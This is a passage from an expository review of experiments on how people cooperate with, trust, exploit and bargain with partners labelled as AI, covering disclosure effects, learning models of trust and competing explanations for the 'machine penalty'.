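One objection to all these games is that an AI has no use for money, so people who know this have little reason to share with it or to expect it to mind losing. In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) first tested this objection for their small model society, in which either humans or bots could be the beneficiaries who receive help, the helpers, or the punishers. Participants did not believe that bots felt a need for money, but they did believe that bots acted as if they wanted it because of how someone had programmed them.

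That belief may be enough for a norm. A person can think that helpers deserve help in return, and apply this to a bot, without supposing that the bot feels anything. Makovi and colleagues' main conclusion is that trust in such mixed groups depends on how far people think others agree about cooperating. This also fits what participants in China guessed about one another. If Makovi and colleagues are right, some of the machine penalty comes from uncertainty over which rules apply to a machine, and it could shrink as people come to agree on those rules.

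### When people see only the group total

In larger groups, people often cannot tell who did what. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut had three people and one bot play a public goods game for ten rounds. The instructions described the bot as either a human or an AI. Each player had 100 tokens a round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.5. The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the round before. After each round, players saw the group's total and their own earnings, but not anyone else's contribution.

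The researchers had predicted lower contributions in groups with an AI label. Instead, contributions under both labels started at 40 to 50 tokens and drifted down to between 30 and 40. Contributions were an estimated 0.4 tokens lower with an AI label, a difference far from statistically significant.

A non-significant difference alone proves little, as the fair agent's wide uncertainty range shows. Mutzner and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, as in the bargaining experiment, with the limit set at 5 tokens, and this one passed. The data ruled out both a drop of 5 tokens or more (p = 0.012) and a rise of 5 or more (p = 0.004), and the 90% interval ran from −3.75 to +2.95 tokens. Any label effect was therefore probably smaller than 5 tokens.

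The 5-token limit may not be small. It is roughly 12% of the average contribution of about 41 tokens, which is proportionally about the same as the fall from 56% to 49% that disclosing ChatGPT caused in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The test rules out a penalty of that size but not one a little smaller. The researchers also had not registered the test in advance, so they could have chosen the limit after seeing the data.

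The interval is probably too narrow as well. The 236 participants played in about 80 groups of three, and members of each group reacted to the same totals. The statistical model accounts for differences between individuals but not between groups. The test would fail if the standard error were about 40% larger. The model also adjusts for what each player contributed in the previous round, so if a label lowered contributions at the start and habit kept them low, the estimate would exclude part of that effect.

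Forty-four participants said afterwards that they had doubted the description of their group, and a label can hardly affect people who don't believe it. Without these participants, the estimated advantage of the human label in the main regression rises from 1.1 tokens to 3.1. The larger estimate is still not significant, but Mutzner and colleagues report equivalence only for the full sample.

The bot's strategy made no reliable difference either. Groups contributed about as much with a bot that gave everything as with one that gave nothing. Players responded to the previous round's total and, above all, to their own earlier contribution. The experiment therefore supports only half of the view, because neither the AI's label nor its conduct made much difference. A single member's behaviour was hard to pick out from the total, and nobody could have traced a low total to the AI.

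Players also could not treat the AI worse than the rest of the group. Every member got an equal share of the pot, so a player could not deny the AI its share without also denying two people theirs. In the bargaining experiment, players could and did make lower offers to the AI-labelled player alone. This difference may explain why the two experiments had different results, and it suggests that the label matters most where people can single out the AI.

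After the ten rounds, participants played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with someone presented as another member of their group. Around half cooperated, with no reliable difference between the labels, and those who had contributed more in the earlier rounds were more likely to cooperate. This shows that a habit of cooperating can continue after a group game that includes an AI, but the study did not test how people treat an AI they face alone.

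### Groups in which every partner seems to be a machine

Each of those groups included three people, so no participant played only with machines. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) ran a repeated public goods game with nearly 2,000 participants, some of whom believed that all their partners were machines. The machine penalty was clear in this experiment. Mutzner and colleagues think the human majority in their own groups may have protected cooperation, which is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

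Makovi and colleagues then let players reward or punish one another. Either power alone raised cooperation with supposed machines, but only the two together removed the penalty. The combination was unusually effective with partners players took for machines, but inefficient with those they took for people. So a designer can close the gap, but the same rules would be a poor choice for a group of humans. To use them only where they help, the designer would have to know which partners players believe are machines.

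## The view that disclosure helps people choose good partners

In most experiments so far, researchers assigned participants their partners. On the third view, this leaves out one of the main uses of a label, which is to help people decide whom to deal with next. Suppose a buyer on an online marketplace has had ten good deals and ten bad ones. If most of the bad deals were with AI sellers, the buyer can learn to avoid them, but only by knowing which sellers were AIs. Disclosure might then reduce cooperation at first and make up for the loss later, as people learn how each kind of partner behaves.

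### A choice between people and bots

Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, tested this idea in three experiments with 975 people. In their version of the trust game, the sender, called the selector, had two possible receivers. The selector began each round with 10 points and asked both candidates the same question, often how much they would return. After reading the replies, the selector either kept the points or invested them in one candidate, who received 30 points and could return any part of them. Both candidates chose how much to return before learning the selector's decision, and the selector saw both amounts at the end of the round.

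Each group had five selectors and ten candidates. In the mixed groups, five of the candidates were GPT-4o bots with instructions on the rules but not on strategy. Everyone was anonymous and the same three players never met twice, so a selector could learn how bots or people tended to behave but could not build a relationship with any one of them.

The bots were much better partners. In the first experiment they returned 19.1 points on average, while people in the same groups returned 11.4. A selector who invested 10 points therefore gained about 9 on average with a bot and little more than 1 with a person. The bots were also more consistent and wrote longer replies, averaging 120 characters compared with 48 for people. A selector who always picked the longer reply would have chosen a bot in 95% of the rounds that offered one.

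Selectors in the first experiment did not know that their groups contained bots, and they showed no preference for the bots. In the second experiment, which lasted ten rounds, Jiang and colleagues told everyone that some candidates could be bots, and in half of the groups an icon showed which ones were. The third experiment repeated this over 18 rounds.

| Experiment | Identity | Rounds | Chose a bot | Chose a person | Kept the points |
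|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Hidden | 1–9 | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| Second | Disclosed | 1–2 | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Second | Disclosed | 6–10 | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| Third | Hidden | 10–18 | 50% | 41% | 9% |

When identity was disclosed, selectors favoured people at first and bots by the end. Both differences in the second experiment are only just statistically significant (p = 0.038 and p = 0.045), but the same reversal appeared in the third experiment.

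The early preference for people does not seem to come from low expectations. In the first two rounds, selectors expected about 13.7 points from a labelled bot and 12.1 from a person, and still chose the person more often. (By the second round they had already seen one set of results, so these are not quite first impressions.)

In the hidden groups of the second experiment, selectors who invested chose bots and people equally often, even though they knew that bots might be present. This casts some doubt on the idea that a general notice could replace individual labels, which looked promising in the one-shot games with ChatGPT. A general notice may avoid the initial penalty, but it doesn't show people which of their experiences were with an AI.

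### How people got the credit for the bots' generosity

Suppose a selector expects 12 points from any candidate, unknowingly picks a bot, and gets 19. The selector now expects more from all candidates, including the human ones. In the next round the selector picks a person, gets 11, and expects less from all candidates, including the bots. Each group is therefore judged partly by what the other returned, which Jiang and colleagues call misattribution.

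They described it with a standard model of learning in which a belief moves part of the way towards each new result. If a selector picks a person who returns R points, the two beliefs change as follows:

new belief about people = old belief about people + a × (R − old belief about people)

new belief about bots = old belief about bots + c × (R − old belief about people)

Here *a* is the rate at which the selector learns about the kind of partner they picked, and *c* is the rate at which the same surprise changes their belief about the other kind. Two matching equations, with their own rates, apply after the selector picks a bot. The rate *c* is 0 when the selector separates the two kinds perfectly, and it equals *a* when they cannot tell the kinds apart at all, in which case they hold a single belief about both.

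For example, suppose bots always return 19 and people always return 11, the selector starts by expecting 12 from everyone, and *a* is 0.3. The selector picks a bot and a person in turn.

| After round | Result | With labels: belief about bots | With labels: belief about people | Without labels: belief about everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | Bot returns 19 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 14.1 |
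| 2 | Person returns 11 | 14.1 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| 3 | Bot returns 19 | 15.6 | 11.7 | 14.9 |
| 4 | Person returns 11 | 15.6 | 11.5 | 13.7 |

If this continues, the selector with labels approaches the correct figures of 19 for bots and 11 for people. The selector without labels keeps moving between about 14 and 16, which is too low for bots and too high for people, and more rounds do not help. It also has no reason to prefer a bot, because both kinds of candidate seem to be worth the same.

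Real selectors made errors in the same directions. In the hidden groups of the first experiment, they expected bots to return 13.7 points, which was more than 5 points too low. Their beliefs about people were roughly right in the first round, but by the last round they expected 13.7 points from people who returned only 9.7. Jiang and colleagues' fitted model predicted selectors' answers better with separate beliefs about bots and people than with a single belief, but only when identity was disclosed.

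Another possible explanation was that selectors recognised the bots from their long replies and avoided them out of dislike. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a shorter conference version, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues checked this for the first experiment. Once they allowed for how much a selector expected each candidate to return, whether the candidate was a bot had no detectable effect on the choice.

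Labels corrected most of the selectors' error about bots. By the last round of the second experiment, selectors expected 18.2 points from labelled bots, an underestimate of less than 2 points, and 13.4 from people. On average, selectors earned 2.7 points a round less than the most they could have earned with labels, and 3.9 less without them.

The third experiment complicates the claim that people can learn only about partners they can recognise, because selectors came to choose bots more often than people even in the groups without labels. But this happened mainly because selectors in those groups switched from choosing people to keeping their points. Disclosure still improved selectors' earnings, though by less than in the shorter game. Jiang and colleagues think the gain was smaller probably because the extra rounds also helped selectors who had no labels.

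### Who gains from better choices

Disclosure can help selectors without increasing total value. An investment always turns 10 points into 30, whichever candidate receives it. Choosing a bot over a person gives the selector about 8 more points and leaves the candidate with about 8 fewer. Disclosure increases the total in this game only if it leads people to invest points they would otherwise have kept, which adds 20 points each time.

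The third experiment shows some sign of this. In the later rounds, selectors who had moved away from people kept their points in the hidden groups but invested in bots in the disclosed ones. Selectors with less accurate beliefs also kept their points more often. But keeping the points in 9% of rounds loses an average of only 1.8 points out of a possible 30, so most of the benefit of disclosure went to selectors at the expense of candidates.

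Human candidates hardly increased what they returned in response to the competition, perhaps because a person who returned more would have improved the reputation of all the human candidates while bearing the loss alone. In effect, the labels gave people a shared reputation, and maintaining it was a social dilemma. In the disclosed groups of the second experiment, people returned less as the game went on, which made up for the earnings they lost by being picked less often. Over 18 rounds this stopped working, and their earnings fell in the second half whether or not identity was disclosed.

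### What the learning depends on

Selectors repeatedly chose among partners of the same two kinds, so they could use what they had learned in later rounds. Someone who sells one house through an AI agent has no later round and bears only the initial penalty.

Selectors who picked the person also saw what the bot would have returned. In ordinary life, people seldom find out how the partner they turned down would have behaved, so someone who starts out avoiding AI may never discover the mistake. Selectors picked labelled bots in about a third of the opening rounds, which suggests that many would have learned something without this extra information, but more slowly. A label is of little use if people cannot tell which partner produced which result, as in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, where players saw only the group's total.

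The bots really were more generous than people. Jiang and colleagues gave the same instructions to five other language models, and all but one returned more than people did. But these bots had no owner who wanted to keep the money. ChatGPT had such an owner in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, and it returned little. A company's sales agent is likely to be closer to the second case, since the company pays for whatever the agent gives away.

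### If the bots were worse than people

Suppose the bots in the worked example return 5 points and people still return 11. Without labels, a selector who meets both equally often comes to expect about 8 points from anyone. Keeping the money yields 10, so the selector stops investing, even in people who would have returned more than that. With labels, the selector avoids the bots and continues to invest in people.

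The case for disclosure is therefore stronger when bots are worse than people, because labels can then enable investments that would otherwise never happen, each worth 20 points to the pair. When bots are generous, labels mostly change who gets the points.

People may learn less readily from a bad experience with an AI than from one with a person, contrary to what this view assumes. In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025), 148 participants played 20 rounds of a trust game with each of six partners, labelled human or AI, whose chance of repaying trust was fixed at 25%, 50% or 75%. Participants trusted both kinds equally at first but came to invest more often in the AIs. They were less likely to stop investing after a loss to an AI than after a loss to a person, and in the model that best fitted their choices, they learned more slowly from an AI's bad results. Investment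 in human partners fell faster when those partners were less reliable, but the AIs' reliability made no significant difference to how investment in them changed.

In the worked example, a selector with a learning rate of 0.3 who expects 12 points from a labelled bot and gets 5 lowers that expectation to 9.9 and stops investing in bots after one loss. With a rate of 0.1, the selector stops after four losses. Both rates are illustrative. A label would still protect people from bad bots, but more slowly than the simple argument suggests.

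However, people do not tolerate bad behaviour indefinitely. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports that participants cooperated less and less with a partner that always defected, after controlling for whether they thought it was a bot or a person.

### Why the penalty did not fade elsewhere

Talal Rahwan and his colleagues, who ran the 2019 prisoner's dilemma experiment, had also hoped that people would learn. Rahwan, a senior author, told Scientific American, "Sadly, we failed at this goal." The penalty lasted through 50 rounds in that experiment and through ten in the three-player bargaining game. Jiang and colleagues saw it reverse within ten rounds, so the number of rounds cannot explain the disagreement.

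A better explanation for the 2019 result is that each participant had one partner throughout. Participants who knew they were playing a bot could not compare its behavior with a person's or switch partners. The bot also adapted to uncooperative partners, so a partner's low opinion of it was partly self-fulfilling. Jiang and colleagues prevented their bots from learning, so the bots stayed generous however selectors treated them.

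Players in the bargaining game could choose whom to deal with, but neither kind of partner was better, because the supposed AIs were people. Godazgar and colleagues found that players kept 5.4 points in two-player deals with an "AI" and 5.3 in those with a "human", a difference too small to be reliable. Someone who learned that the label meant nothing had no reason to prefer "AIs", and could still gain by offering them less if they accepted. Players labeled human offered more to "human" opponents than to "AI" ones, and this gap grew slightly over the ten rounds.

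The prisoner's dilemmas in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* are closer to Jiang and colleagues' design in one respect, because participants met a new partner of the same labelled kind in each of ten rounds. They could learn that the cooperative AI kept its word, but many still defected against it, and their guesses about what other participants would do were split between cooperating in return and exploiting it. A selector in a trust game earns more by trusting a partner they have found to be reliable, whereas a player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma who knows their partner will cooperate can safely do the same but gets the highest payoff by defecting.

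## Why people treat a counterpart labelled AI differently

People who defect against an AI they expect to cooperate are not acting out of distrust. Trying to reduce the machine penalty by proving that an AI keeps its word will therefore not change their behaviour. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the penalty, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What people expect the AI to do | Where the penalty should appear | If a person receives the AI's earnings |
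|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Defect | Where cooperating is risky | The penalty stays |
| Exploitation with little guilt | Cooperate | Where betraying a cooperator pays | It may shrink |
| No beneficiary | Anything | Where helping the AI costs money | It disappears |
| Different norms | Whatever seems normal for a machine | It depends on the norm, and the AI may even get better treatment | It depends on the norm |

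People may exploit an AI because they feel little guilt about it, or hold back from cooperating because the money would benefit nobody. These explanations overlap, since people may feel little guilt precisely because nobody has lost anything. They predict different behaviour when a person receives the AI's earnings. People who hold back only because the money would benefit nobody should then treat the AI as they would treat a person, but people who feel no obligation to a machine may go on exploiting it.

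### What players expected and what they did

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) asked players to predict their counterpart's choice, to test whether people cooperate less with AI because they distrust it or because they are willing to exploit it. Americans played one of four one-shot games with another person or with an AI that cooperated as often as people had in the same role. In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player, who chose between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player.

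| Decision | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

The cooperation participants expected from a person and from the AI did not differ significantly in any game. The best evidence that distrust does not explain the difference in treatment comes from the trust game, where the second player had already seen the first player cooperate. Three quarters of second players repaid a person, but only a third repaid the AI.

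Chicken helps test whether people distrust the AI, because distrust should increase cooperation in that game. Two players who both defect get nothing, so a player who expects the other to defect does better to cooperate and take 20 points. But people cooperated with the AI 13 percentage points less often than with a person. This result and the one from the prisoner's dilemma are weaker than the trust game result, because Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests for both, and two-sided tests would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance.

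They used the stag hunt to check for rivalry. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 50 points instead of 100 but leaves the other player with none, which might appeal to someone who mainly wants to beat a machine. Cooperation fell from 86% to 80%, but the drop was not statistically significant. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real gap of that size. Dvorak and colleagues found the same six-point drop with ChatGPT in a much larger sample.

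A wish to exploit the AI cannot explain lower cooperation in the stag hunt, because a player who defects against a cooperator earns less than one who cooperates. Among players who predicted that their partner would cooperate, 98% cooperated with a person and 91% with the AI. Karpus and colleagues attribute this difference to players being less confident in their predictions about the AI. This mild distrust suggests that players can expect the same from an AI as from a person and still hesitate to rely on it.

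The instructions may also have helped make expectations so similar, because they described the AI as developed to care about the outcomes of its decisions much as people do.

### Expecting an AI to be rational

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, named the AI opponents but did not describe them as similar to people. In their guessing game, three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. A player who expects the others to choose about 50 should choose a lower number. If they expect the others to reason this far, they should go lower still, and so on down to zero, where all three tie and share the prize.

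The 72 students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Three chose zero against other students, and eleven did so against the models. Of those eleven, six said the models could reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone could share the prize.

The students overestimated these models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which both chose 50. The mistake didn't hurt their results, since any number below 50 would have won. The evidence for a difference in expectations is fairly weak, because everyone played against people first and may have learned to choose lower numbers. In one of the four sessions, the students played the human version of this game before any other. Without that session, the gap in average choices falls from six points to four and is no longer significant.

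People who expect an AI to be more rational might expect it to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma but to cooperate in a repeated one. Distrust could therefore be reasonable in some games, depending on how the AI is described, even though it explains little of what Karpus and colleagues found.

### Motives that cooperation rates conceal

Predictions are also useful when people seem to treat humans and AI alike. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri had 402 people in the United Kingdom play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. A label identified each partner as human or AI and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. Participants cooperated with 50.7% of partners labelled human and 47.8% of those labelled AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

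The researchers sorted the defections by what the participant had predicted. Multiplying their percentages through gives each motive as a share of all choices:

| Choice and prediction | Partner labelled human | Partner labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 50.7% | 47.8% |
| Defected, expecting the partner to defect | 34.6% | 30.7% |
| Defected, expecting the partner to cooperate | 14.7% | 21.5% |

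People were about seven points more likely to exploit partners labelled AI, but about four points less likely to defect while expecting the partner to defect. These changes largely cancelled out, so an experiment that recorded only choices would have found almost no effect of the label, even though people were defecting for different reasons.

The table does not fully separate distrust from selfishness, because someone who defects and expects the partner to defect may be selfish and would have defected anyway. People may also excuse their own defection by claiming they expected a human partner to defect, and feel less need for an excuse with an AI. The second players' choices in the trust game avoid both problems, because those players knew what the first player had done.

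The partner's labelled gender mattered much more than whether the partner was an AI. People cooperated with 58.6% of partners labelled female and 39.7% of those labelled male, a 19-point gap, compared with three points for the AI label. When they defected against a "female" partner, they had expected her to cooperate 49% of the time, compared with 18% for a "male" one. The same pattern appeared with AI partners, so people seem to apply at least some of their expectations about men and women to machines labelled male or female.

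Bazazi and colleagues suggest that the gender labels made the AI seem more human, which may be why the AI label reduced cooperation less overall than in earlier experiments. They could not test this because every AI in the experiment came with some statement about gender. The AI label significantly reduced cooperation only with "female" partners, from 62.2% to 55.0% (p = 0.038), and one such result in four comparisons could easily be chance.

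### Guilt in the United States and Japan

If people exploit AI because they feel little guilt about it, the penalty should be smaller where they feel more guilt. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) reports trust game and prisoner's dilemma experiments with 600 people in Japan, using translations of the original instructions, and compares the results with those of the Americans in the 2021 paper.

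| Cooperation rate | United States, with a person | United States, with the AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Distrust cannot explain this difference. Second players in the United States, who often failed to repay the AI, expected slightly more cooperation from it than from a person, while those in Japan expected less (70% against 82% for a person).

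Karpus and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their claim that exploitation of AI is absent in Japan. Second players there cooperated ten points less with the AI than with a person. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one it measured across the two games, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that no gap exists. There is better evidence that the gap was smaller among Japanese second players than among American ones (p = 0.006), although the two countries did not differ reliably among players who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

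After each game, the participants rated six emotions from 0 to 6. Americans who had defected against a cooperative partner rated their guilt at 1.5 on average when the partner was a person and 0.7 when it was the AI. In Japan, average guilt after exploiting the AI was 2.5, and people felt much the same about exploiting either kind of partner. They also reported more anger and disappointment after exploiting the AI than Americans did. Still, average happiness after exploiting the AI was high in both countries, at 5.1 in Japan and 5.7 in the United States.

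These ratings are consistent with the guilt explanation but don't establish it. Players gave them after the result, and only those who had betrayed their counterpart could report how it felt. The people who would have felt guiltiest may have cooperated for that reason. An experiment could test the explanation by trying to raise or lower guilt before the choice and seeing whether cooperation rises or falls with it.

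Karpus and colleagues offer several reasons, which they present as speculation, why people in Japan might feel worse about exploiting an AI. People there may be more inclined to believe that machines have feelings, more concerned about their reputation, or more likely to imagine a person who stands to gain or lose.

Nobody received the AI's points in either country, and the instructions did not suggest that anyone would. Yet 56% of second players in Japan and 34% in the United States gave up 30 points of their own so that the AI could have 70. These players cannot have been indifferent to payoffs that benefit nobody, unless they imagined that someone would benefit.

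### When a person may receive the AI's earnings

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, varied the beneficiary directly. They had 78 participants in Osaka bargain over 100 points for ten rounds, with either other participants or GPT-5.4. The first player proposed a split. The second player could reject it and make a counteroffer, and the first player could reject that and make a final offer. Each rejection multiplied the first player's eventual payoff by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

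Two players who cared only about points could work backwards from the end:

1. In the third stage, the second player would accept almost nothing, so the first player could count on about 100 × 0.6² = 36 points.
2. In the second stage, the second player would have to offer 60, which is worth 60 × 0.6 = 36 to the first player. That leaves 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16 to the second player.
3. In the first stage, the first player could therefore offer 16 and keep 84.

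Almost nobody offered as little as 16. The amount offered above 16 roughly measures the proposer's generosity, or their fear that the other player would reject a low offer.

A third of the participants bargained with people. Another third bargained with an AI and knew that its points would not count towards anyone's pay. The rest also bargained with an AI, but they had an even chance of being paid either for their own points in a randomly chosen round or for the points an AI in the same role had earned from a different participant. Points that a participant left to the AI could therefore add to another person's pay.

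| | Human opponent | AI, earnings go to nobody | AI, earnings may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Participants' opening offers of exactly 50 (out of 130) | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Share of opening offers below 50 that participants accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

Proposers gave the AI about 3.5 points less than they gave a person, whether or not anyone could receive the AI's earnings. But responders almost stopped rejecting unequal offers when a rejection might cost another participant money.

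Fu and colleagues think the proposers' strong bargaining position may have outweighed any concern for a beneficiary. Proposers may also have expected the AI to accept less. Participants facing an AI were slightly more likely to say afterwards that they had been testing how little their counterpart would accept, though the difference was marginally significant. So a low offer to an AI is not clear evidence that the proposer didn't care about its payoff.

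The payment rule also changed the participants' own incentives. Their points counted only half the time, so rejecting an offer cost them half as much in expected pay as it did with the AI whose earnings went to nobody. Rejections still became rarer, and offers did not rise even though being generous as a proposer also cost half as much. Both results are more convincing because the lower costs should have led to more rejections and higher offers.

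A more serious problem is that the researchers never explicitly told participants that another person might benefit. They said only that participants' own pay might depend on an AI's earnings. Most participants understood the rule, but many said it had little influence on them. Some may also have vaguely thought that letting the AI earn more would help them personally, which would be a selfish reason to accept.

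The sample is also small, with 26 people in each group. Participants rejected 18 unequal opening offers from the AI whose earnings went to nobody and three from the AI with a possible beneficiary. Because each person played repeatedly, a few who often rejected unequal offers could account for much of the difference. The reported significance (p < 0.001) comes from a test that treats every response as independent.

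Fu and colleagues describe other experiments that support the same conclusion. In one-shot ultimatum games, Ozkes and colleagues (2024) found that people were more willing to give up money when an algorithm's earnings went to a person.

Having a human beneficiary does not remove the whole penalty against AI. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, a real person kept whatever ChatGPT earned, and people still treated ChatGPT worse. Describing the AI players as delegates did not clearly help in the three-player bargaining game either. A beneficiary may still make the penalty smaller. After gaining from another player's trust, people returned 8% less to a player represented by ChatGPT than to one who decided in person. In the 2021 trust game, where nobody received the AI's points, the share of Americans who repaid the AI was less than half the share who repaid a person. The two experiments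 differ in too many ways to attribute this contrast to the beneficiary alone, but it is about what one would expect if a beneficiary removed much, but not all, of the penalty.

### Different norms for different machines

People may also think that different rules apply to machines. In the second half of the Osaka experiment, responders rejected unequal offers from people more often than similar offers from the AI whose earnings went to nobody. Fu and colleagues suggest that responders had come to see a person's low offer as a deliberate breach of fairness and the AI's as less blameworthy. Participants who bargained with an AI also reported less anger and retaliation.

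A norm of this kind could depend on the type of machine. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, had 30 people play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against each of three partners. The researchers introduced them as a human, a rule-based AI and a language model, but all three were GPT-4 Turbo. The participants cooperated 54.0% of the time with the supposed human, 47.5% with the supposed rule-based AI and 47.7% with the language model. These averages conceal a difference between men and women:

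| Cooperation rate | "Human" | "Language model" | "Rule-based AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 men | 58% | 51% | 42% |
| 15 women | about 50% | about 44% | 53% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the overall averages. The paper gives 42.4% for women with the language model, but this appears to be a copying error, since the same figure and the same spread appear for men with the rule-based AI.)

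With 15 people in each row, the standard error of a typical entry is about 3.5 points, and the researchers compared men and women on four measures. GPT-4 Turbo also adapted to each player, so it may have behaved differently under the three labels. Women's apparent preference for the rule-based AI is therefore too uncertain to rely on, though it is worth testing again.

The much larger British experiment gives some support to the difference between men and women in the overall penalty. Men cooperated with 47.9% of partners labelled human and 42.7% of those labelled AI, while women cooperated with 52.9% and 51.9%. If the two AI labels in the smaller study are averaged, men again show a clear penalty, cooperating 58% of the time with partners labelled human and 47% with those labelled AI, while women show hardly any. Bazazi and colleagues attribute the men's gap to a greater tendency to exploit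 AI.

Neither kind of AI could benefit from the points, so that gives no reason to treat them differently. Yet 26 of the 30 participants said they had punished or rewarded the language model more than the rule-based AI, and 19 were keener to outscore it. If they played as they said, they treated the language model more like a social partner, but not always better.

People sometimes do more for a teammate they think is a machine than for one they think is a person. Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams*, gave each member of an online team a segment of the work. Participants could see how their teammates were doing and step in to help. All the teammates were programs that behaved in the same way, but some were labelled artificial and others had human-like cues. Participants put about a third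 less effort into making up for the human-like teammates than for those labelled artificial.

Participants gave more help to a teammate that seemed to be a program, which is hard to reconcile with a general unwillingness to make an effort for machines. Team competition cannot explain the gap, because it was similar when participants received a fixed payment. Getu and colleagues suggest that people get less non-monetary satisfaction from helping a teammate who seems human, perhaps because they expect a human colleague to do their own share but see correcting a program's work as part of using it. If so, the extra help would not show that people care more about the program.

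However, people do not always apply different norms to counterparts with different labels. In Mutzner and colleagues' public goods groups, where nobody could single out the AI, the label made little difference.

### Which explanations survive

General distrust is the weakest of the four explanations. It doesn't explain the results of the trust game, where second players had nothing to fear, or of Chicken, where it predicts the opposite of what happened. But uncertainty about what an AI will do probably matters when two players need to match each other's choices. In the coordination game of Dvorak and colleagues, for example, people picked the popular planet less often with ChatGPT, although neither selfishness nor indifference to the AI's payoff gave them a reason to do so.

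The best-supported explanation is that people are more willing to exploit an AI, and the evidence is strongest for Americans. The evidence that they do so because they feel less guilt is only correlational. Part of the reason is probably that no person benefits from the AI's points. The most useful next experiment would repeat the 2021 trust game with some second players certain that a named person will receive the AI's points and others certain that nobody will.

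Norms are the only one of the four explanations that can easily account for extra help given to artificial teammates, and they may also explain why the penalty is smaller in Japan. But researchers can find a norm to fit almost any result afterwards. Wang and colleagues came closer to a real test when they asked participants in China to guess how often others cooperated. Researchers could make the explanation falsifiable by asking people beforehand what others would approve of for each kind of machine and each task.

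## What people do when the counterpart may be an AI

Most of the experiments behind these explanations labelled the counterpart as either human or AI. Outside the laboratory, people more often know only that AI is widely used and that the other party might be an AI or might be taking advice from one. They therefore have to choose a single way to treat a counterpart who could be either.

### Human counsellors under suspicion

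People also sometimes suspect that a human counterpart is an AI. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examined 75,777 WhatsApp conversations with an Indian crisis helpline, where trained people answered without AI assistance. The share of conversations in which clients voiced a suspicion that they were talking to an AI rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% by March 2025. The true rates were probably higher, since some clients must have wondered without saying so.

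Clients tended to suspect an AI when their questions went unanswered or the replies were repetitive, impersonal or slow, all of which might also happen with a busy person handling several chats. Of the 1,157 clients who raised the question of whether they were talking to an AI, 250 said they wanted a human and two said they would prefer an AI.

Counsellors usually reassured clients, and 82% of those clients then became less suspicious or let the matter drop. When counsellors steered the conversation back to the client's problem without answering, only 48% let it drop. The counsellors chose how to respond, so the clients they didn't answer may have been harder to reassure. Some clients may also have been reacting to the helpline's automated opening messages. An AI can type the same reassurance, so it works only while people believe it.

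Mixing human and AI writing may itself make readers wary. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes a 2019 study by Jakesch and colleagues on Airbnb host profiles. Readers trusted an all-human set and an all-AI set about equally, but in a mixed set they trusted the AI profiles less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) calls this the "Replicant Effect" and argues that Amazon is a similarly mixed setting because readers can suspect any book of being AI-generated. But survey participants lose no money by distrusting a profile, so experiments with money at stake are a better guide to cooperation.

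### Teammates who may be consulting AI

Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, recruited 241 people from the University of Bonn's volunteer pool and put them in groups of four. A third could not use AI and knew that nobody else in their group could either. Another third could not use AI but read that the ban did not cover everyone, so others in their group might use it. The remaining third could use AI and read that some of the others might be deciding without it. The main comparison is between the first two conditions, which differ only in whether other members might be using AI.

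Everyone played a public goods game once, with 20 tokens each, and each token in the common pot paid every member 0.4 points. They then played a weakest-link game, in which each player divides 20 hours between private work and a joint project. The project pays according to whichever member puts in the least:

payoff = 20 − own hours + 1.6 × (fewest hours put in by any member).

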